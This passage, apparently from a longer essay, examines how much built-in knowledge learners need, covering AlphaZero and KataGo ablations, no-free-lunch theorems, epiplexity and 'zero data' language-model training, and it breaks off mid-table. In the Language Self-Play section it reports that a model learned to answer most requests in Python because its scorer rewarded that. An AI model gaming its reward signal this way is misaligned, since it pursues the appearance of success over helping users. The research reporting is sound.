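Search adds several hundred rating points to both AlphaZero's network and Leela's, but Leela's network without search comes close to AlphaZero with it, so a better network can make up for much of what search adds during play. However, Leela's networks had also learned from games played with search. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a related network on 500 million such games, and it reached a rating of 2,347 by playing its most probable move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a later Leela network that reaches grandmaster level the same way.

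The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a list of computer players on which Stockfish was rated 3,652 and Leela 3,444 in April 2026. Search-free chess is good evidence that a network can learn much of what a search finds, but it leaves largely open how strong a network would become if its data were produced without any search. KLENT's results address that question more directly.

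### The layout of the network

AlphaGo Zero's network differed from AlphaGo Lee's in two main ways. It used residual blocks, which add their input back to their output, and it produced both move probabilities and position evaluations, for which AlphaGo Lee had separate networks. Silver and colleagues trained all four combinations of these choices and tested each with the same search. Residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points, and using a joint network added about 600 more.

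All four networks learned from the last 2 million games of an earlier AlphaGo Zero run, so the experiment compares how well different layouts learn from an expert's games. It doesn't show how well they would learn from their own. In self-play, a better layout's small early advantage could grow, because stronger players produce better training games, or a weaker layout might catch up given enough time.

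The residual networks were also much deeper, with 39 layers in the main stack compared with 12, so residual connections may not account for all of the improvement. One network also runs faster than two, which lets the search examine more positions in the same five seconds. Silver and colleagues think this explains part of the joint network's advantage, but they give more weight to learning two related tasks together. The joint network was slightly worse at predicting moves and better at evaluating positions.

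KataGo's test of global pooling avoids the problem of borrowed games because each version trained from scratch on its own. Global pooling computes averages and maxima over the whole board and makes them available everywhere, so a fight in one corner can affect the evaluation of a move in another. Removing it made almost no difference early on, but after two days the version without it was 176 points weaker. The value of a layout can therefore depend on how long training has run, as in the earlier example of designs whose ranking reverses after a longer run.

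The grid-shaped input, the third item on DeepMind's list, is optional in chess. Ruoss's transformer received each position as a line of 77 characters in a standard chess notation, and had to learn which characters stood for neighbouring squares. However, it had 15 billion examples to learn from, and a better description of the board can greatly reduce the computation needed.

Monroe and Chalmers compared three ways of telling a small chess transformer where the squares are. In a transformer, each square gathers information from other squares, and the designer has to decide how to represent their positions. Many methods assume that nearby items matter most, which suits text and photographs but not chess, where a bishop in one corner can attack the opposite one. With the simplest method, which labels each square separately, the network predicted the right move 57.4% of the time. A second method,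 with an adjustable number for each distance and direction between squares, raised this to 58.2%. The most flexible method, which learns a separate set of numbers for every pair of squares, reached 59.3%. Doubling the size of the network adds about 1.5 percentage points, so switching from the simplest method to the most flexible one helped slightly more than doubling the network.

Monroe and Chalmers call this a domain-specific enhancement. It removes an assumption about distance that is wrong for chess, so the network can learn the right relations, but it contains no information about how the pieces move. In their largest trained network, they found that most attention heads (the components that determine which squares the network uses information from) followed the moves of a particular piece, such as the diagonals of a bishop. The network learned these patterns from the games, though the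 designers had made them easy to learn.

### The tuning

Silver and colleagues do not report how well AlphaGo Zero would have played without the automatic optimization of its search settings, so we can't measure how much this step contributed. AlphaZero is a partial test because it also used the settings tuned for Go in chess and shogi. It beat the champion programs in both games, which suggests that most of the tuning was not specific to Go.

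One exception was the exploration noise, which DeepMind set separately for each game. The right amount depends on the number of moves available. An empty Go board offers 361 points, while a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. In KataGo, Wu replaced the fixed setting with a formula that divides a constant by the number of legal moves, so nobody has to choose a setting for each game.

Wu also tested the length of the search. Longer searches produce better moves for the network to imitate, but the program finishes fewer games and so has fewer results for learning to evaluate positions. AlphaZero used 800 simulations for every move. KataGo ran a long search on a quarter of its turns and a much shorter one on the rest, and learned only from the positions with long searches. The best of the five fixed lengths Wu tried needed 1.37 times as much training to reach the same strength.

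### A weakness that survives a new architecture

If a designer's choice of network shapes what a program learns, it might also shape what the program fails to learn. Researchers can test this with a weakness that superhuman Go programs share. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, one of these programs. The opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. It won 97% of its games against one version of KataGo, even though amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to carry out the attack by hand and defeated several superhuman programs with it.

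KataGo's developer suggested that convolution might cause the vulnerability. To decide whether a group is safe, a convolutional network has to pass information from point to point around it, and a method learned on ordinary groups might fail on one that forms a large ring. The explanation was reasonable, because all the vulnerable programs whose designs were public used convolutional networks.

To test whether a weakness in KataGo came from its convolutional network, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, replaced that network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained the new program only on games against itself, so it could not pick up the weakness from a convolutional program. It learned more slowly than KataGo and was weaker with the same amount of search, but with a very long search it played at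 about the level of top professionals.

The transformer program had the same weakness. An attacker adapted to it won 78% of their games, even though the program examined 65,536 positions before each move. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games when the program searched less. Even that is notable, because the original attacker loses to amateurs and should not be able to beat a program this strong at all.

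Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, though they allow that a much deeper transformer or some other architecture might avoid it. They suspect that self-play is the cause. When a program plays only opponents that share its weakness, training does little to correct it, because neither side has learned to exploit it. If so, the weakness comes from the program's experience, but the designers chose to limit that experience to games against itself.

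Adding the missing experience helped only partly. KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions, and the program learned to defeat the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that used a larger ring and won 56% of its games against an updated version with a very long search. They also put a program through nine rounds of training against successive attackers. It learned to beat nearly all the attacks it had seen, but a fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computation, still won 81% of games when the program used a moderate search. Amateur Go players can learn to recognize the ring once someone explains it, whereas the programs mostly learned to handle the particular versions they had trained against.

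## Why no learner is free of bias, and how a few rules can yield much knowledge

Experiments on board-game programs show that designers can remove or replace many of the parts they supply. Learning theory shows that they cannot remove everything, because a learner with no built-in preferences cannot learn. It also helps explain how AlphaZero's rules and training method, which take little space to write down, can produce a large network that plays superbly.

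### Sixteen possible functions

Suppose a machine has a lamp and two switches, A and B. Each switch is off (0) or on (1), and together they determine whether the lamp lights. There are four possible settings, and the lamp could be on or off for each, so the machine could follow any of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. A learner tries three of the settings, and the lamp stays off each time. Two functions still fit:

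| A | B | Lamp that never lights | Lamp that needs both switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two functions differ only on the setting the learner has not tried, so any prediction will be right for one and wrong for the other. The same happens for any other results, since the three trials can turn out in eight ways and each leaves two functions. Over all 16 functions, every learner therefore predicts the fourth setting correctly exactly eight times. This is true both of a learner that looks for the simplest pattern and of one that always predicts the opposite.

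Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, set out the general result, one of the "no-free-lunch" theorems. If all possible functions count equally, every learner has the same average accuracy on cases it has not seen, which is 50% for yes-or-no questions. This applies even to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. Researchers train each method on part of the data, test it on the rest and keep the one with the fewest errors. Averaged over all possible functions, "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the method with the most errors, does just as well.

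In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give an example in which someone predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three mornings, there are eight possible sequences of breakfasts and 128 rules for predicting each breakfast from the earlier ones. Every rule makes no mistakes in exactly one of the eight sequences, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

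### The assumption that all functions are equally likely

If all 16 functions are equally likely, the lamp has a 50% chance of lighting at the fourth setting, both before the learner tries anything and after it has tried the other three. Results at some settings are therefore no evidence about the rest. Rao and colleagues, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, described this in 1995 as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". As one would expect, all learners do equally well in such a universe.

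The effect of the assumption is easier to see in a formula:

expected accuracy = Σ P(f) × A(f)

The sum runs over all possible functions f. P(f) is the probability that f is the true function, and A(f) is the learner's accuracy on unseen cases when f is true. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert similarly describes a learner's performance as an inner product of two lists with one entry for each function. In the lamp example, every P(f) is 1/16 and the learner is right for eight functions, which gives 8/16. But suppose that, among machines whose lamp stays off in the first three trials, broken lamps are nine times as common as lamps that need both switches. A learner that predicts "off" will then be right 90% of the time, and one that predicts "on" only 10%. A learner does well when its bias matches the probabilities of the problems it meets.

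Wolpert argued that nobody can justify a preference for one learning method without assuming something about the world. He did not claim that all methods work equally well in practice. He also defended assigning equal probabilities to all possible worlds as the average case, since for every set of probabilities that favours one method, another favours its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this defence raises the same problem again, because it treats all the sets of probabilities as equally important. They think Wolpert needed a reason to assign probabilities to possible worlds at all, and did not give one.

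Some versions of the theorem also assume that all inputs are equally common, but real inputs tend to cluster. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) gives a version for uneven inputs. It also shows that the amount of training data sufficient for good generalization depends on how widely the inputs are spread and can be far smaller than the number of possible inputs.

These replies weaken what the theorem seems to imply for practice, but somebody or something still has to provide a bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* describes how statisticians do it. Those who use Bayes' rule state their expectations in advance, as probabilities. Others provide a bias as they go along, by deciding which hypothesis to test next. Statistical theory does not specify which expectations or hypotheses to choose, so people have to decide.

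### What remains without the assumption

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim that needs no probabilities. Any method that goes from data alone to a conclusion does badly in some situation where another method does well.

A 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows why no learner is free of bias. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence that it gets entirely wrong by running the program and always writing down the digit it did not predict. That sequence still follows a definite rule, so a second program that contains the rule gets every digit right.

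This is enough to show that every learner has an inductive bias, and that the bias will be wrong for some learnable problems. Marcus cited Wolpert's theorem against the idea of a completely blank system, but he needed only this weaker claim. Some learners can still be better than others. The philosopher Gordon Belot proved that certain prediction problems have no best method, because every method has a rival that succeeds in all the same cases and in others too.

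Sterkenburg and Grünwald also object to treating a learning method as something that takes in only data. Many standard methods need a second input, a set of candidate functions that somebody has chosen. Empirical risk minimization, for example, picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. If the examples are independent and come from the same source, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

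√(ln(number of candidates) ÷ (2 × number of examples))

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the difference is at most 1.9 percentage points. A method that picks the candidate with the most errors will end up close to the worst one. Once someone has chosen the candidates, there is therefore a good reason to prefer the method that picks the one with the fewest errors.

On this account, a general procedure can be free of any particular bias until people give it one. In AlphaGo Zero, gradient descent looks like the general procedure and the network's layout looks like the bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the two are much less clearly separated in deep learning. A large network's layout rules out few functions, and much of what it learns therefore depends on its implicit biases.

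### One preference for many problems

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real problems tend to be simple and that neural networks are biased toward simple solutions, so one broad bias can serve many subjects. The paper disputes the conclusion, which people often draw from the theorem, that every problem needs a specially designed learner.

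They measure the simplicity of a string of digits x by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs x. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a low complexity, because a program can print "01" half a million times. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Among all binary strings of a given length, at most a fraction 2^(1−k) can be output by a program at least k bits shorter than the string. For k = 21, that is less than one string in a million. Treating all functions as equally likely therefore gives nearly all the weight to functions with no pattern for a learner to find.

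Goldblum and colleagues show that real data are different by using trained networks to compress a dataset's labels. Recording which of ten equally likely labels a picture has takes about 3.3 bits, but only about 0.014 bits if a network gives the correct label a probability of 99%. Even with the description of the network included, the total was much smaller than the uncompressed labels for the image collections and for most of the data tables they tried.

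Simple solutions also come with a guarantee. With probability 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n)

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest self-contained description of the learned function, and n is the number of training examples. With 100,000 examples and a description of 1,000 bits, the two error rates will differ by less than 6 percentage points with 99% probability, but if the description is a million bits long, the formula guarantees nothing. The formula does not depend on the subject matter, so the same guarantee covers photographs and airline delays.

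To test how widely this preference applies, Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data into small pictures, with one pixel for each column, and trained a convolutional network on them. Its assumption about neighbouring pixels is wrong for tables, but the network still predicted new cases well, and the simplicity guarantee accounted for most of its performance. This shows that a convolutional network has a second, broader bias that can work even when its assumption about neighbours fails. Convolution itself may not have helped with the tables, since a network without it might have done better.

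Some of this preference exists before training. Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences of ten binary digits using copies of the language model GPT-2, each with new random weights. Simple, repetitive sequences appeared exponentially more often than complex ones. These copies had not been trained on any data, so the preference must come from the architecture and the way the initial weights are set. Trained copies had an even stronger preference, which suggests that training on structured text adds to it.

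Goldblum and colleagues also question how much human judgment it takes to choose an architecture. Suppose a computer tests 100 million designs on 20,000 examples kept out of training and picks the best. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that the chosen design's error rate on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test result with more than 99% probability. Picking one design out of 100 million conveys less than 27 bits of information. Marcus suspected that much unseen human judgment goes into such choices, but in principle a computer could make them if someone supplied the designs.

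A preference for simplicity is not completely neutral, because what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. Switching languages changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any string by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for a huge dataset, but it can decide which of two short patterns is simpler. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* counts the choice of language as part of the inductive bias. It also suggests that datasets may be simple partly because of how people classify and collect things. If so, the people who prepare the data deserve some of the credit for a learner's success. This explanation applies less to self-play, where the positions come from the game.

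Simplicity does not guarantee success either. In Putnam's argument, a program only slightly longer than the predictor generates the sequence that defeats it, so a short predictor can fail on a simple sequence. The case for simplicity depends on which problems people actually meet. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it highly implausible that machine learning depends on any general assumption about the world, and expect each application to involve its own assumptions. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that one preference carries over to very different subjects, but not that it is the best choice for each.

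The theorem and its replies show that some bias is unavoidable, so no learner is literally a blank slate, but they don't settle whether the bias has to be domain-specific. Buckner's moderate empiricist could accept a general preference for simplicity, while a nativist could accept the theorem and argue that people also need specific knowledge of objects or language. The Go experiments suggest that both kinds of bias can be useful, since AlphaZero learned without special Go features but KataGo learned faster with them.

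### Why older measures find almost nothing in AlphaZero

A bias need not contain the knowledge a learner ends up with. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and that AlphaZero's training method is also short to describe. Yet its network has tens of millions of weights. At four bytes each, 20 million weights fill 80 megabytes. AlphaZero trained on no human games, so where did the information in those weights come from?

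According to the two best-known theories of information, AlphaZero's training produced hardly any new information. Claude Shannon's theory measures how surprising an outcome is. An outcome with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a certain outcome carries none. The training uses random numbers, but a computer can generate them from a short starting number, called a seed. Once the rules, the training program and the seed are fixed, the final weights are certain, provided the computers always carry out the steps in the same order. The weights therefore contain no new information in Shannon's sense. More generally, a fixed calculation can never output more Shannon information than its input contains.

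Kolmogorov complexity gives almost the same answer:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

The output of a calculation is at most as complex as its input and program together, apart from a small constant. We can describe AlphaZero's weights by writing down the rules of the game, the training program and the random seed, and leaving the reader to run the program. That description is far shorter than the 80 megabytes of weights.

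Perfect play has an even shorter description. A method called minimax, which takes only a few lines of code, follows every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and works backwards, assuming that each player always picks the best move. But the computation grows exponentially with the size of the board, so nobody can run it for chess. Neither Shannon's nor Kolmogorov's measure counts computation, so by both measures a chess champion's knowledge adds almost no information to the rules of chess.

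### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues define a measure that takes account of how much computation an observer can afford. For data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit. They select the program P* that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

The first part is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. The length of the selected program is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X) = |P*|, which measures the structure that the observer can find. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what still looks random.

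An invented example shows how the time limit changes the answer. Suppose there are three ways to describe a dataset of 10,000 bits.

| Program | Length in bits | Bits left to record | Total | Finishes in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the data as random | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | Yes |
| Uses recurring patterns | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | Yes |
| Runs the exact rule behind the data | 300 | 0 | 300 | No |

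Within the time limit, the program that uses patterns gives the shortest total, so the epiplexity is 2,000 bits. For an observer with unlimited time, the epiplexity falls to 300 bits. AlphaZero's network resembles the program that uses patterns, and minimax resembles the short program that takes too long to run.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate epiplexity from their training. A network's loss is the number of bits it needs to record each new piece of data. If Pᵢ is the network after i steps, Zᵢ is the next piece of data and P_M is the final network, then

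epiplexity ≈ Σ [log₂(1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ)) − log₂(1/P_M(Zᵢ))]

This is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 4 bits to 2 over a million pieces of data, the area is about a million bits. If the data are pure noise, the loss never falls and the area is zero. If the data have a very simple pattern, the loss might fall steadily from 4 bits to 0 within 1,000 pieces, and the area is only 2,000 bits.

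The estimate is rough because it subtracts one upper limit from another, which does not give a reliable limit on the result, and because it does not guarantee that the implied program finishes in time. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method, in which one network learns from data that another generates, but it takes 2 to 10 times as long. The area method usually gives figures several times larger, though the two methods rank datasets similarly. Some work on pre-training language models with zero data uses epiplexity as a check.

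### Three rules of eight bits each

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight combinations, and the rule gives a 0 or a 1 for each, so eight bits specify the rule.

They trained transformers to predict how a row of 64 cells would look 48 steps later. For each rule, they estimated the epiplexity of a dataset of 100 million predicted cells. Rule 15 produces regular patterns, which the networks learned almost at once, so both the epiplexity and the remaining randomness were low. The networks made no progress on rule 30, whose output they could not distinguish from random data. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide, and the loss kept falling slowly throughout training,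 which gave a high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so we can't use either measure to tell how much there is to learn from a rule's output.

Another experiment with rule 54 used 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first predicted intermediate rows four steps apart. With little computation, the direct approach was better, and its epiplexity rose as the networks learned more patterns. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step approach suddenly became better and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned the short rule itself and had enough computation to apply it repeatedly. No computer has nearly enough computation to do the same for chess.

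Prediction can also require abilities that the process that generated the data lacks. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. Generating the data took only running the rule and hiding the cells. To predict the result, a network had to work out which hidden values fitted what it had seen so far, and five hidden cells have 32 possible combinations of values. The more cells they hid, the higher the epiplexity.

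These results make it plausible that AlphaZero extracted much structure from a few rules, but they do not measure how much. The size of its network is a poor guide to how much it learned, because many of the weights may be redundant. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can find, whether or not that structure helps it win at chess.

### Does writing the rules supply what follows from them?

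The rules of chess determine whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play. AlphaZero's designers wrote the program that turned those rules into a trained network. Someone could therefore argue that people supplied everything, since the finished weights follow from the rules, the program and the random seed. Kolmogorov complexity and Leibniz's comparison with veined marble both support this view.

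*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that a learner that sees only a simulator's output may have much to discover, but if it also receives the code, the epiplexity of the output given that code can collapse. DeepMind gave AlphaZero such a simulator, so it had nothing to learn about how a move would change the board.

But using the simulator to find the best move would require following an astronomical number of lines of play to the end. No real computer can do this, so most of the structure in good play remains to be found even when the rules are known. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a computer can search the whole game almost instantly, so a trained network would give it no useful knowledge beyond the rules.

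One can argue that the people who write a game's rules do not supply the knowledge that follows from them, because determining a fact is different from knowing it. Mathematicians who write down axioms do not know every theorem that follows, and we credit whoever finds a proof. Chess players spent centuries working out openings that the rules had always allowed. If writing the rules supplied that knowledge, the inventors of chess would get the credit for every champion's skill, and DeepMind's programmers would get none for copying the rules.

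The rules of a game supply everything about good play in the sense that they determine which moves are best, but they supply very little of the ability to find good moves in limited time. A program with the rules, a search and random weights plays badly. Competence is the ability to find good moves in limited time, so AlphaZero gained most of its competence through the computation it did in training. Its designers still deserve credit for the method that made this computation productive, because an exhaustive search of chess with the same rules and computers would have made no useful progress.

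## Claims of learning from zero data in language models

AlphaZero could use computation to become good at chess because it had the game's exact rules to explore. Nobody has written down such rules for English or everyday reasoning, so language models normally learn from enormous amounts of human text. Since 2025, however, several research groups have reported training language models with "zero data". One group means this almost literally, because its networks start with random weights and never train on text, pictures or anything else collected from the world. The others start with a base model, which has already learned to predict human text, and improve it without supplying further examples.

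### Two networks and a universal machine

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of two transformers that both start with random weights. One, the generator, writes short computer programs. A simulated machine runs each program and outputs a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). The other transformer, the learner, trains to predict each byte from the ones before it, as a language model does with text. The machine is universal, meaning that with enough time and memory it could carry out any calculation a computer can, so the designers did not have to decide in advance which kinds of pattern the learner would meet.

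The machine's programming language has eight basic instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract 1, repeat a loop, print a byte or read in a random one. Every string of these instructions is a program that runs, even if it does nothing useful. In an ordinary programming language, almost everything a network with random weights produced would cause an error.

In each round, the machine runs the generator's newest programs along with some earlier ones and slightly altered copies of successful ones. The learner takes one training step on the outputs, and the generator gets a reward for each program. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding outputs that were hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by printing random bytes, from which there is nothing to learn. They settled on

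reward = | g · P(θ_past − θ_now) |

Here g is the gradient, which shows how the learner's error on this output would change with each of its weights. θ_now are the learner's present weights, and θ_past are its weights halfway through the training so far. P scales each weight's contribution as the training algorithm does.

Suppose the learner has only two weights, and training since the halfway point has changed the first by 3 and not changed the second. If we ignore P, a program whose output has the gradient (2, 0) earns a reward of 6, because it affects the weight that training has been changing. A program with the gradient (0, 2) earns nothing, although its output is just as unfamiliar. Output the learner has already mastered has a gradient close to (0, 0), so it earns almost nothing. Random bytes should also earn little, because they push the weights in no consistent direction.

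### What the learner picked up

Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner, without further training, on web text, computer code, small photographs, speech, music, DNA and formal mathematics, all converted to bytes. Its predictions improved steadily as they used more computation for self-play. They also varied the reward in learners with a million weights. The table gives the errors in bits per byte; a predictor that treated all 256 byte values as equally likely would score 8.

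| How the system chose programs | Web text | C code | Photographs | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator with the final reward | 5.34 | 4.16 | 5.96 | 2.27 |
| Same rewards, shuffled among the programs | 5.96 | 4.79 | 7.14 | 2.91 |
| Random programs, no generator | 7.75 | 7.92 | 7.83 | 3.93 |
| Reward with its sign reversed | 10.62 | 10.60 | 10.59 | 7.67 |

An error of 5.34 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 40 equally likely bytes. That is much better than choosing among all 256, but a model with this error could not write a sentence. Some of the improvement comes from very simple regularities. The DNA data use only eight of the 256 possible bytes, so a model that detects this can cut its error from 8 bits to 3, compared with the 2.29 bits the small learner reached.

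With shuffled rewards, the system still kept about three-quarters of its advantage over random programs on text and more than a third on photographs. The reward helps, but other parts of the procedure probably matter too. One may be the scheme for altering programs, which is designed to preserve a variety of lengths and loop depths.

Access to every possible program is not enough. When Cowsik and colleagues trained learners on programs drawn at random from the same language, with shorter programs more likely, additional computation helped much less. None of the 164 million random programs they searched printed a Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. The generator produced all four kinds by round 512, after writing roughly half a million new programs.

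They also compared self-play with training on hand-designed grammars. Such a grammar builds a sequence by repeatedly replacing symbols according to fixed rules, much as a sentence divides into phrases and the phrases into words. The grammars were random, but people had chosen their nested structure, which suits language. Learners trained on them predicted text and code better than the self-play learners did, but were much worse at predicting images, music and speech. Similarly, KataGo's Go-specific inputs speed up learning in Go but would be useless in chess.

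The self-play learner also did better at working out a rule from examples. Without any change to its weights, it learned to reverse strings, look up pairs it had just seen and follow a series of storage operations with almost perfect accuracy once it had enough examples. When adding two numbers, it first copied earlier bytes, then began to get the lower half of the binary digits right after about four examples and the upper half after about eight. The learner trained on grammars did well only at looking up pairs.

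### What people supplied to the two networks

Both networks use the Llama design, a standard transformer layout. Cowsik and colleagues also added ten macros to the programming language, each a single symbol that stands for a longer piece of code. They chose patterns that human programmers often use, because these seemed to make self-play more efficient. One macro multiplies a number by three and puts the result in the next memory cell. Their example program that prints 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on repeats this macro in a loop. The random programs had the same macros, so the macros cannot explain why self-play found such sequences sooner, but they make the discovery less surprising.

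The researchers also chose the reward, after trying several at small scale. They tuned the learning rates and other settings by measuring the learner's error on real web text and DNA. Neither network trained on these data, but Cowsik and colleagues acknowledge that the settings leaked a limited amount of information. A few numbers contain too little information to have taught the learner English, though they may have steered the system toward the kinds of pattern found in natural data.

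This system would need almost no changes to work on a different subject, so it is closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero by Silver and colleagues' test for domain knowledge. It still starts with a substantial set of algorithms and formats by Marcus's broader count.

All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, less than a tenth as many as Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer. Nobody yet knows whether the improvement would continue in much larger models.

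### Universal structure and contingent facts

Even a much larger model could not learn everything this way. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish universal structure, such as copying, repetition and nesting, from contingent information, which is specific to a particular world. A system could discover from computation alone that sequences often repeat, but not that Paris is the capital of France. They express the idea in a formula for a model's error:

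L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the number of weights, and D_c and D_u are the amounts of contingent information and universal structure the model has learned from. E is the error that would remain in any case, and the other letters are constants. Self-play increases only D_u, so the error levels off at a higher value than it would with real data.

The researchers compared how quickly error above the floor shrinks. On web text, the exponent for computation was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about 25% of that error. Published exponents for models trained on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, which correspond to reductions of about 10% to 20%. Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that universal structure accounts for an important part of what language models gain from more text. The comparison is only suggestive because it relies on an assumed formula and measures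 improvement toward different floors, and a model can approach a high floor quickly but still predict badly.

A more practical test was to continue training the self-play learner on natural data. It needed 320 million tokens (here, bytes) of audio, while an identical network that started from random weights needed 496 million. For image data, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. Self-play reduced the natural data needed by about a third, though this excludes the computation used for self-play. By the end of training, the two networks' errors were much closer, so the benefit was mostly faster learning.

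### Starting from a base model

The other projects apply reinforcement learning to models already trained on human text. Typically, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes responses like the successful ones more likely.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The "zero" means that DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, V3-Base, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The rewards depended on whether an answer was correct and in the required format. In its first announcement of the result, DeepSeek reported that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, had risen from 15.6% to 71.0%.

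V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero, was trained on data collected from the internet. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge these data may have included the outputs of other companies' models. R1-Zero may therefore have started from a model already trained on examples of worked reasoning, although its name suggests otherwise.

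R1-Zero also needed a supply of questions with known answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed this need by having one model both set problems and solve them. Each problem involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. If the program doubles a number and adds 1, the input 3 gives the output 7. The model might have to predict the 7, find an input that gives 7, or write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. For the last task, it also gets a short description of the program, because infinitely many programs fit the same pairs, just as both a line and a curve can fit the same three points. The description serves as an inductive bias.

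Python runs the programs and checks the answers. The model earns 1 for a correct solution. For setting a problem, it earns

1 − s, if 0 < s < 1, and otherwise 0

where s is the share of its own attempts that succeed. A problem that it solves in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875, while one that it always or never solves earns nothing. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say that the model could have started without it. That is possible because a base model can already write Python and follow written instructions, neither of which a network with random weights can do.

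The best version with 7 billion weights averaged 50.4% on programming and mathematics tests, versus 48.6% for the best rival, trained on 57,000 human-selected examples. But the gain depended heavily on the starting model.

| Base model | Average before | Average after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
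| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

Meta makes the Llama models, and Alibaba makes the Qwen models. The two larger Qwen models started with almost the same score, but the bigger one gained more, so a base model's initial score does not fully measure what the model contributes. Llama also gained only 4.5 points from a method that used human mathematics problems, which suggests that the starting model limited the gains from both methods.

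### Self-play without exact answers

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used self-play for ordinary instructions, such as questions and requests for writing. One copy of a model wrote instructions that were hard to answer well, and another copy answered them. Python can check a calculation but not whether an essay is helpful, so a second network scored the answers. The starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had already been trained to follow instructions.

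The researchers also wrote a long prompt for the copy that invents instructions, and a seven-point checklist that the original model used to judge the quality of each exchange. They added the checklist because self-play sometimes degenerated into nonsense. With one scoring network, the model learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not this was useful, because such answers got high scores.

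In comparisons judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the self-play model beat the original model 40.6% of the time. When the same starting model was trained on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, it beat the original 40.9% of the time. Kuba and colleagues count ties separately, so the original would win a third of comparisons with itself. Self-play almost matched training on a ready-made dataset, but both gains were modest. "Data-free" means that people supplied no new training instructions. The model still had the facts, the reasoning habits and perhaps the values it had acquired from human text.

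Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, report that self-play of this kind often stops improving early or even makes a model worse. A model that sets its own problems tends to return to familiar ones and to reinforce its own mistakes. Their system, R-Few, mixes in a small part of a dataset of 232,000 questions from the web. Starting from a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, they compared average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

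| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
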